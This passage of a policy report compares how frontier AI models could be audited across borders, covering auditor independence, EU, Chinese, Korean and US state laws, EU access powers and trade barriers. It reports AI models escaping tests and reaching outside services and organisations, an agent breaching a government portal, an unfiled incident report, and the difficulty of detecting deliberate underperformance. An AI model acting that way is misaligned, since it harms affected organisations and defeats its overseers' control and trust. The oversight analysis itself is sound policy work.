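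Congress responded with new rules, but companies still pay their auditors. In listed American companies, a committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, which is barred from selling the client many kinds of consulting. The partner in charge must change every five years. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so no single company can punish it by withholding payment.

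These rules have reduced the conflict, but bad audits still happen in countries with similar rules. The Chinese property developer Evergrande overstated its main subsidiary's revenue by about $78 billion in 2019 and 2020 while PwC was its auditor. Chinese authorities fined PwC's mainland firm and suspended it for six months in 2024. Hong Kong's securities regulator settled its own investigations in April 2026, according to Accounting Today's *Court to review Evergrande liquidators' challenge to audit watchdog* (2026). This doesn't prove that PwC went easy on Evergrande to keep its fees, since an auditor can also miss fraud because it was careless or was deceived.

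Better evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly selected group of factories. A central fund paid those auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

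The conflict could be worse in AI because auditors would have so few clients. A large accounting firm has thousands and can afford to lose one. An AI auditor whose only clients are five frontier developers paying similar fees would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and urge research into other ways of paying auditors. One good candidate is the Gujarat model, under which developers would pay into a fund and a public body would assign the auditors. Foreign regulators might trust the results more if they had a say in which auditors were eligible.

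### An overseer for AI auditors

Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, argue that governments should require AI audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under public oversight. The auditors would examine the data, the model and how the company uses it. In their example, an insurer advertises fair prices but charges some neighbourhoods more. An auditor with access to its systems traces the problem to old accident data, which customers could not have seen.

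Brundage and colleagues propose a closer copy of the PCAOB, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. As of December 2026, AI has only fragments of the financial system:

| Layer | Company accounts | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the company reports | IFRS or US GAAP | No common standard |
| How the auditor checks it | ISA or American standards | Proposals, such as the four grades in *Frontier AI Auditing* |
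| Who audits | Large private firms | A few small private groups |
| Who inspects the auditors | The PCAOB and its foreign counterparts | Nobody |

The bottom row matters more after the White House accord, under which companies are due to hire external auditors by 31 December. None of the accord's four layers assigns anyone to check how well those auditors work.

This approach would appeal to a foreign regulator because it would inspect the auditor's file without needing access to the AI model. Suppose an auditor in country A clears a model after 1,000 attempts to make it give a particular dangerous answer. An inspector from country C reads the file and sees that 1,000 attempts were too few to find a rare fault reliably. Country C can reject the conclusion without logging in to the model, obtaining its weights or running new tests. If the file contains working attack code, the inspector could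 read those pages in a secure room and leave without a copy, as American inspectors do with some personal data in Chinese audit papers.

An inspector who sees only the auditor's file cannot test the model on a question the auditor forgot to ask, so somebody still needs access to the model itself. The PCAOB's approach is also slow for AI. Its reports on the two Chinese firms appeared about six months after the fieldwork ended, which was acceptable because the accounts they covered could no longer change. Developers update AI models often, and Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically once the facts behind them change. An overseer of AI auditors would therefore have to read files within days or weeks.

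Some evidence suggests that foreign oversight improves audits. The 2025 speech cites accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux, who found that audits tended to be better where the PCAOB could inspect, even in places with a good local regulator. This is a correlation, and the countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways.

### Could market access open AI developers' files?

The timing strongly suggests that the threat of delisting changed China's position. Over a decade of talks had failed, and then China signed within 20 months of the new law. The PCAOB credits Congress, though it has an interest in doing so because Congress decides whether the board exists. China also had its own reasons to settle, because its companies wanted foreign capital and Luckin had damaged the reputation of honest ones. But those reasons mattered more once the alternative was losing the American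 market. The threat worked without being carried out, since no company ever had to stop trading under the law.

For AI the same kind of threat would be much stronger in some directions than in others:

| Regulator | Developers | What it could withhold | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | American | A large market of paying customers | Considerable, unless Washington retaliates |
| United States | Chinese | Its market, cloud services and advanced chips | Limited, because anyone can download many Chinese models |
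| China | American | Very little, because the leading American chatbots are not on sale there | Weak |
| A small country | Any | A small market | Weak alone, better in a group |

A stock exchange can stop trading a share at once, but nobody can withdraw a model already on millions of computers. The 2020 law also gave companies a clear way back into the market, which was important to its success. The US government's campaign against Chinese AI abroad doesn't offer Chinese developers one.

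Developers can also leave a market, as PetroChina did. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A company that leaves an exchange can no longer sell new shares to investors there, but people in the EU could still be harmed if someone misused the withheld model elsewhere.

Financial and AI audits also expose different secrets. Financial audit papers may reveal a company's contracts and customers, but a rival couldn't use them to reproduce a company like PetroChina. The papers from an audit of an AI model's internals might help a rival build a similar model. A government is therefore more likely to share the papers from a black-box audit, and demanding papers on a model's internals first could prevent an agreement on black-box audits.

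The EU could run the most informative trial by making access to its market depend on whether its officials can inspect the working papers of a developer's outside auditor. It would set a fixed deadline and give excluded developers a simple way to return to the market. The condition would have worked if an American developer that had previously refused then handed over complete papers on a model the officials chose, and kept doing so after they published a serious fault. It would have failed, even in one of the world's largest markets, if the developer instead delayed its best models in Europe or Washington forced the EU to drop the condition.

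A trial with China would need something that Chinese developers want and the other side is willing to give. The United States could offer to let a Chinese model back into government-approved use, or to relax a limit on chips, once inspectors had read the papers of the model's auditor. Beijing would almost certainly ask to read an American auditor's papers in return. The United States never faced that demand on a comparable scale in finance, because few American companies list their shares in China.

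## Do national AI laws ask for the same evidence?

Even if two governments agree to read each other's audit files, the files may be of little use because each regulator has to apply its own law. A file that proves a developer complied with Illinois law may omit evidence that the EU or China requires.

The laws overlap most on catastrophic risks. The EU, South Korea and three American states all make developers of the largest models assess and reduce serious risks, so one set of test results could serve most of these jurisdictions. The laws differ more on who must comply, what counts as an incident and how much an examiner may see. Most of the evidence China requires is different and concerns what chatbots tell the public.

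### What each law requires

| Place | Who must comply | Risks covered | Main evidence | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10^25 training operations | Health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society | Technical documents, model tests, risk assessments, incident reports | AI Office, or experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
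| China | Generative AI services open to the mainland public | Political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial harms | Security assessment, samples of training data, test answers | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |
| South Korea | Developers of certain models from 10^26 operations; separate duties for high-impact uses | Life, physical safety and basic rights | Results of risk assessment, plans for handling incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
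| California and New York | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophes | Published safety framework, reports on each release, incident reports | State offices and attorneys general | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million, in New York |
| Illinois | As in New York | As in New York | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Private auditor and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
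| Australia (planned) | Developers of the most advanced models | Safety and security | Risk assessments, outside evaluation, incident reports | A new regulator | Not yet set |

A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The EU can also fine a company just for refusing an information request, wherever its headquarters are (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In South Korea, a developer that neglects its safety duties risks a fine only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem. The Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the law took effect in January 2026.

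The American state laws are nearly identical. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. They also define catastrophic risk the same way. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

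Illinois uses the same definition but adds an audit, which has no counterpart in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer complied with the Act, including whether it followed its own safety framework. The report must describe the auditor's method and the information reviewed, which a foreign regulator would need to judge the work.

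The Illinois audit has two weaknesses. The developer writes the framework, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. The developer may also redact the report to protect trade secrets or security, and the Act gives even state officials access only to a redacted version. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would let officials inspect the full report. It would also have the state set the minimum access for auditors and, from 2029, limit the work to auditors it has accredited.

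Other states are focusing first on the auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California passed laws to set standards for AI auditors and ban unregistered ones, while Virginia ordered a study of licensing. A European audit firm would presumably have to register before auditing a developer in California. Congress could still override much of this. A bipartisan draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would suspend state AI laws for three years.

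China's Interim Measures have no computing threshold. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm. A 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee lists 31 risks to test, eight of them under "core socialist values". The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it is supposed to answer. Staff also check at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

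China's tests are the most precise in any of the laws, so a foreign laboratory could easily repeat them, but it would be measuring compliance with Chinese speech rules.

The Australian government announced a plan to regulate AI on 10 November 2026, in response to the OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal, but there is no bill yet. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists third-party evaluation, incident reports and regular disclosures about safety frameworks among the planned duties. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that ministers are also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps against harmful conduct by their models.

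It is unclear when Australia will legislate on AI. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, writes that the government intends to legislate in early 2027, but EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that it has set no date for introducing the legislation. Because the legislation has not yet been introduced, Australia could still copy another country's definitions and forms, which would be much easier than aligning them later.

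### The EU's access rules

The AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 explains what this access involves and is the fullest legal description of an audit interface so far.

Before an evaluation, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the tools, components, conditions and deadline. The developer must then provide access on those terms. The AI Act allows an evaluation when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Commission needs to investigate systemic risks across the EU, so it is not a routine check on every release.

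| Access the Commission may require | What an examiner could do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Send large numbers of test questions automatically |
| Internal access | Use tools or versions that customers never see |
| Source code | Study the safety filters and other software around the model |
| Model weights | Compute gradients, fine-tune the model and study its internal states |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which model is running and how the company has set it up |
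| Inspecting and changing the system state | Alter the model's hidden instructions during a conversation and watch the effect |
| Every level of access that employees have | Run tests that the company's own safety team can run |

The decision can also set a minimum connection speed, which can determine whether a test is possible. Looking for a one-in-10,000 fault takes about 30,000 attempts per question, or 6 million for 200 questions. That would take about a week at ten attempts per second, but more than two months at one per second. The regulation also bars any technical limit that would "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation.

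The Commission can order the developer to switch off logs of what the examiners do, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supports this power because a developer that watched the tests could adapt the model to them. Without the logs, however, the developer would be less likely to notice if someone stole an examiner's login, so the Commission would be wise to keep its own log.

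The Commission can have independent experts carry out the evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from its scientific panel. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether they share ownership, staff or resources with an AI developer, and any contract they have had with one over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto.

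The EU's rule on auditors' contracts with developers makes it harder for one auditor to work under several laws. Illinois requires developers to hire and pay their auditors, so an auditor that had just finished an Illinois audit would have a contract that counts against it with the European Commission. The Commission can still accept such an auditor, but the rule could affect most of the few organisations able to test a frontier model thoroughly, because most of them work under contracts with developers.

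Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, commented on the draft in April 2026. He welcomed access to weights and infrastructure, citing METR's warning that its 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 could not reliably detect a model that deliberately underperformed. He also asked for changes, and the Commission made some of them, such as requiring experts to declare their interests. It also gave developers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The draft had set a minimum of 14, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

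Uuk proposed requiring the Commission to publish a summary of its findings and to allow more time for complex or risky models, but the final text still requires neither. It also doesn't mention versions of a model without safeguards. This last gap probably matters least, because the Commission can demand the same access as a developer's employees, and developers' own safety teams normally test such versions.

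The missing summary is more serious for other countries. Only the Commission and its experts have access, so a regulator in Seoul or Canberra would benefit only if the Commission shared what it found. The regulation also sets no technical standard. Each decision can specify a different connection, and a developer that built one for the Commission would not know whether it would satisfy any other regulator.

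The European Commission can keep a model off the EU market before a full investigation if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. No other law in the comparison combines such deep access to a frontier model with such a direct way to stop its release. The AI Office began more cautiously, by sending written questions.

### One release in four places

Suppose a company in Singapore with annual revenue of $2 billion has trained a model called Heron using 2 × 10^26 operations. It wants to release Heron in the EU, South Korea, Illinois and China in February 2028. Assume the laws stay as they are, South Korea's other conditions for large models apply, and the company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act.

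| Evidence | EU | South Korea | Illinois | China | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of training operations | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not a trigger | Reuse, after checking what each law counts |
| Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks | Needed | Part of the general risk assessment | Needed | Not among the 31 risks | Reuse the results |
| Security of model weights | Needed | Part of risk management | Needed | Separate cybersecurity rules | Reuse most of it |
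| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office | Risk management system | Published online | No close match | Reformat |
| Summary of test results | Full report to the AI Office | Report to the ministry | Public, in machine-readable form | Chinese filing | Reformat |
| Yearly compliance audit | No identical duty | None | Needed | None | Findings may help elsewhere |
| Effects on fundamental rights | Part of systemic risk | Encouraged for high-impact uses | None | Overlaps only on discrimination and privacy | Little reuse |
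| Political content tests | None | None | None | Needed | No counterpart |

The most expensive evidence to produce is also the easiest to reuse. Heron's developer might spend two months testing whether the model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The same test log could support the EU report, the Korean risk assessment and the Illinois summary. The company would still have to translate and shorten the log, but that would cost much less than repeating the tests.

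Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) finds the same pattern, with transparency reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports appearing in California's and New York's laws and in parts of the EU's AI Act. A common file could begin with those documents. Sharing the Illinois auditor's conclusion would be harder, because a finding that Heron's developer kept its promises would not satisfy the AI Office if it thought the promises were too weak.

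Laws differ even on how to count training operations. Illinois counts fine-tuning and other major changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. The EU's guidelines also count computing used to generate artificial training data. Two honest developers could therefore report different totals for the same work. A common file should list each stage separately so that every regulator can add up the ones its law covers.

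The Chinese tests would produce thousands of answers that no other regulator needs. A European official might see some refusals as a fault, for example if Heron declined to discuss a historical massacre. The EU's fundamental-rights evidence is easier to share, because South Korea's law also covers basic rights and encourages companies to assess the effects of high-impact systems, but the Illinois Act doesn't require this evidence.

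### Form, threshold and value

Some of these differences concern only form. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries, while New York's otherwise similar clause does not. Developers must renew their disclosure statements every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. Software and translators can handle such differences.

Differences in threshold are harder to reconcile. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold but below those of South Korea and the American states, so its developer might have no test file to share with South Korean or state regulators. Regulators could solve this without changing their own thresholds by accepting evidence prepared for the strictest one.

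Laws that require incident reports differ on which incidents count. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a single death. In Illinois and New York, a developer must report within 72 hours, but only after one of four events: stolen or altered weights led to death or injury, a catastrophic risk caused harm, loss of control led to death or injury, or a model deceived its developer to escape its controls in a way that clearly raised catastrophic risk.

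Even if the two American laws had been in force, the Medicare breach might not have been reportable under either. Australia's prime minister called its direct effects minor, so it seems to have fallen far short of a catastrophe. The developer would have had to report it only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way the laws describe. Australia might therefore have received no earlier warning under a promise to "share reportable incidents".

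The laws also differ on who may receive a report. New York's office may pass incident reports to "other governmental entities", and the law does not limit these to American ones. The Illinois law lists the state's own legislature, governor and agencies, and the federal government as recipients. A foreign regulator would therefore be more likely to receive a report from New York, but only if the office chose to share it.

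No file or threshold can remove differences in values. Two governments can agree on how often Heron refuses political questions and still disagree about whether it should refuse them, so the results from testing such behavior belong in a national annex, separate from the shared file.

### Mappings between frameworks

A mapping, or crosswalk, lists the corresponding clauses of two frameworks. In 2023, Singapore and NIST, the American standards agency, published one for Singapore's AI Verify framework and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Japan and NIST published another in 2024.

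Mappings between frameworks help a developer find evidence it already has, but they match requirements by topic and don't compare standards of proof. Suppose two frameworks both require security testing, but one regulator accepts a two-page summary and the other expects 6 million test attempts. A mapping would pair the two requirements even though the summary would satisfy only one regulator.

A mapping between laws also can't make a regulator accept foreign evidence. The Illinois and New York laws have almost the same text, but neither state recognises compliance with the other's law. New York lets a developer follow federal rules instead of its own only for incident reporting. Illinois allows this more broadly, but the federal rules must include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. Neither law has a similar clause for the EU, South Korea or any other foreign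 system. If two American states with matching definitions do not accept compliance with each other's laws, a mapping between EU and Chinese law will not achieve much by itself.

### Article 39 and foreign assessors

Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, an assessment body established outside the EU can do the work of an EU notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU. The body must also meet the EU's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

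If South Korea signed such an agreement, a Korean laboratory could assess a facial recognition system and issue a certificate valid throughout the EU. The developer would not need a second assessment by a European body. The EU already has mutual recognition agreements with several countries for products such as radio equipment.

But Article 39 applies to high-risk AI systems that need an outside assessment. It does not cover general-purpose models, which the AI Act assigns the Commission to evaluate. For those models, the nearest equivalent is the Commission's right to appoint independent experts. The appointment rules in Regulation 2026/1755 do not require the experts to be European, so the Commission might be able to appoint a foreign laboratory. But the laboratory would be working for the Commission, and the EU would not be recognising an audit done for another government.

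Article 39 is still worth using first for facial recognition and medical products, which have clearer purposes than general-purpose models and whose audits reveal fewer dangerous secrets. If the EU can't reach an agreement on these, it is unlikely to recognise foreign audits of frontier models.

### One audit for five medical regulators

Medical device makers already have a shared audit. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one private auditor visits a manufacturer and checks its quality system for Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The programme became fully operational in 2017, and the EU is only an observer.

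The auditor begins with ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device companies, and adds the requirements of each country where the manufacturer sells. It grades each fault on a common scale from 1 to 5. If it finds a fault of grade 5, or more than two of grade 4, it must tell the regulators within five working days. The regulators also assess the audit firms.

Each regulator then decides what to do with the report. Canada requires a certificate from the programme for all but the lowest-risk devices. The American regulator accepts the report in place of most routine inspections but can still send its own inspectors if it suspects a problem. The audit doesn't count as approval to sell a device in any of the five countries.

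This is the best model for sharing audits of AI developers. One auditor could check a company's security, incident records and release decisions, then add a section for each country's law. Illinois could use the result for its yearly audit, and Australia could write the same audit into its planned law. A common scale for faults and a five-day warning would also give foreign regulators information they now receive late or not at all.

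An AI version would be harder for two reasons. Medical regulators already had ISO 13485, while regulators of frontier AI have no comparably detailed standard in common. The medical programme also audits the manufacturer's procedures, not the device. A similar AI audit could confirm that a company tests every model before release, but someone would still have to decide whether Heron was safe enough.

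### Recognition with a ceiling

Governments also share security checks on products such as firewalls and operating systems. About 30 countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and India but not China, belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. A laboratory licensed in one member country tests a product, that country's government scheme certifies it, and the other members accept the certificate.

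Common Criteria has seven assurance levels, and higher levels require more evidence about how the maker designed and tested the product. Members of the arrangement once recognised certificates up to level 4. Since 2014 they have generally recognised them only up to level 2, unless the product meets detailed requirements that members wrote together. A smaller group of European countries has accepted much higher levels from one another for products such as smartcards.

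AI regulators could copy this structure. Many countries could accept black-box tests of a released model, because any of them could repeat the tests and catch a careless laboratory. They might accept deeper tests only where they had agreed on every step, and share white-box findings only within a small group. China could join the black-box level without giving anyone access to its developers' weights.

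The weakness is that the evidence that is easiest to produce would be accepted most widely. A certificate from a black-box test might reassure a small country, although the model could have a rare fault or a skill that its safeguards hide but do not remove. The certificate would have to show its level prominently and list the risks the laboratory could not test.

### What would settle how much regulators can share

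Nobody has measured how much AI evidence regulators would accept from one another. Regulators in the EU, South Korea, Illinois and perhaps Australia could find out by reviewing the same complete test file for one released model. Each would mark every item as acceptable, acceptable after reformatting or unusable, and give a reason. If most rejections concerned language or layout, a common file would solve much of the problem. If regulators rejected the tests because they did not trust the laboratory, they would first need shared oversight of auditors.

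The first Illinois audits, due after January 2028, offer a way to test whether evidence gathered under one law is useful under another. Developers must publish redacted copies of the audits, and the EU AI Office can ask the same companies for documents about the same models. The Office could then compare the audits with those documents and publish which of the auditors' findings it could use.

Regulators would also have to rely on the evidence for important decisions. It would be convincing if South Korea ordered a developer to fix a fault based on a European test, without repeating the test. It would be more convincing if South Korea accepted a European finding that a model was safe, because a regulator that wrongly clears a model has to answer to its own public.

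## What legally blocks a foreign regulator from examining a model?

Even when two laws require the same evidence, a regulator may have no legal way to get it, because the model, records and engineers are in another country. The obstacles are limits on the regulator's authority abroad, trade-secret protections, source-code clauses in trade agreements, export controls, data-transfer laws and state secrecy.

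Export controls and secrecy laws are the most serious legal barriers, because a government can use them to forbid access that a developer is willing to give. The other rules mostly limit what a regulator can demand from an unwilling company. The EU had a more basic problem in 2026, when it spent months negotiating for access to one American model. Lawyers still dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents it is now looking into.

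### Powers that stop at the border

A state may write rules for foreign companies that do business on its territory, but it may not use its powers on another state's territory without permission. An international court set out this limit in the *Lotus* case of 1927.

The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU, to whom the AI Office can send its demands. The European Commission can fine a company that ignores them. But European officials cannot enter a data centre in Texas and copy files, and American courts traditionally refuse to collect another government's fines. The Commission would have to take the money from the developer's European assets or keep its model off the EU market, and neither would affect a developer with no business in Europe.

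Governments can waive the limit by agreement, and close allies sometimes do. Under an agreement in force since October 2022, British and American authorities investigating serious crimes can demand data directly from technology companies in the other country. The agreement does not cover routine supervision of AI companies, so a regulator could not use it to examine a model.

### Five months of talks over Mythos

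In spring 2026 the European Commission had no power to compel access to models, even from companies that sold them in Europe, because its enforcement powers did not begin until August. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability had caused alarm, to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. The UK AI Security Institute had tested it directly. The Commission still had no access after "four to five meetings" with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

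OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber unprompted. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said this would also be an ideal outcome of the talks with Anthropic, but avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested Mythos. The Commission had not yet decided which of its offices would receive OpenAI's model.

As far as is publicly known, Britain got in first because Anthropic agreed to it, not because British law was stronger.

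Anthropic later offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing a later version, Mythos 5. The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

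The EU gained access to Claude Mythos 5 after five months of negotiations, according to the headline of BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ENISA received the model three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention a formal order, although the Commission's new powers were more than five weeks old. Those powers may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, but nobody has yet tested them against a refusal. ENISA's job also differs from the AI Office's. Its tests could help Europe defend its networks without establishing whether Anthropic complies with the AI Act.

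### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office titled its first written questions, dated 24 August, "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, notes that developers whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions.

Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people, or AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

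The AI Office then sent more requests about the Hugging Face break-in and another incident from the summer, in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

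Written questions avoid the problem of borders because the company collects the evidence itself. But the Commission would usually need logs, a whistleblower or access to the model to discover that an answer was misleading.

Companies may also fail to report incidents at all. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May. OpenAI's models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

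### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes a test?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He thinks it is a stretch to treat an agent as "put into service" because it escaped.

An unnamed Commission official took the opposite view, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory, and that the Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU.

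The Commission took a broader position in a statement to Soares, saying that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around when a product enters the market.

Both sides can cite the Act's text. Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the Act, and that phrase could be read to describe an agent loose on the internet. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data about a system's intended purpose, which does not fit an accidental escape well.

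Recital 97, an explanatory passage that guides courts but does not bind them, is just as awkward. In the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a developer has no duties for a model that it uses for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to the relevant duties. The next sentence excludes models used only for research before release.

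This matters because an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Andrš (2026) quotes that finding from OpenAI's technical report in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, and warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover what they keep in-house.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four readings of the Act that would cover internal use. One covers a developer, European or foreign, that makes a system available for its own use in the EU. That reading would not easily cover a model that an American company runs only in California. California's own law is clearer because, as Apollo Research points out, it expressly mentions internal deployment.

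The Commission's case seems strongest for a model that the company already sells in Europe, or uses internally for work essential to a product sold there. Freshfields reports that Commission guidelines count such internal use as placing the model on the market. The case is weakest for a research prototype that nobody outside the company was meant to use, though that may be the kind of model most likely to behave in ways its developer didn't expect.

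The uncertainty affects reporting too. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law prohibits people from improperly taking or revealing valuable information that a company keeps confidential, such as a training method. A regulator with a legal right to the information is not taking it improperly, and the EU's trade secrets directive leaves such rights intact. A developer therefore cannot refuse a valid AI Office demand just because the answer contains a secret, but it can refuse a regulator that has no legal right to the information. Its lawyers will probably cite trade secrets when it does.

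The greater difficulty is sharing the findings with another regulator afterwards. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, and allows it to share them with a foreign regulator only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. In the United States, a federal official who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime.

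If the American testing centre found that a model could break into hospital networks, it could probably report the danger to South Korea without revealing a secret, but explaining the developer's unreleased safeguards might reveal one.

A contract can solve much of this. The developer could agree before testing that named regulators may read the full report if they protect it as the first regulator does. This would take little effort, and governments could make it a standard term of voluntary testing agreements.

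### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements restrict a government's power to demand source code, the instructions that programmers write. Technology companies wanted these clauses because they feared governments would pass their code to local competitors.

One legal barrier is Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among 12 countries including Japan, Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom. It bars members from requiring access to source code owned by a company from another member as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. Canada therefore could not require Heron's imaginary Singaporean developer to show its code before selling the model to Canadians.

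The clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. Commercially negotiated contracts may still include access to code. Governments can also rely on the agreement's general exceptions, for instance to protect human life or their essential security, but the clause itself has no exception for a regulator's investigation.

The clause is of limited use to frontier AI developers because the United States and China are not members. Most leading developers could use it only if a subsidiary in a member country owned the software.

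Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, protects American developers' source code and the algorithms expressed in it. But it lets a regulator require a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, with safeguards against disclosure. So Canada could demand code from OpenAI after an incident, but a rule that every developer must deposit its code before any sale would probably break the agreement.

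American policy on these clauses has changed more than once. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, partly to leave itself room to regulate technology companies. But a trade deal it signed in October 2025 bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to give access to source code or other proprietary technology as a condition of doing business there. How far such a clause restricts auditors depends largely on whether it has an exception for investigations, as the USMCA's does.

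| What the regulator demands | Does a source-code clause apply? |
|---|---|
| API access or test results | Probably not |
| Model weights | Unclear under the CPTPP and USMCA; broader wording about technology might cover them |
| Software that filters the model's answers | Yes, if the agreement protects its owner |
| Code for investigating a particular incident | The USMCA allows it; the CPTPP has no specific exception |

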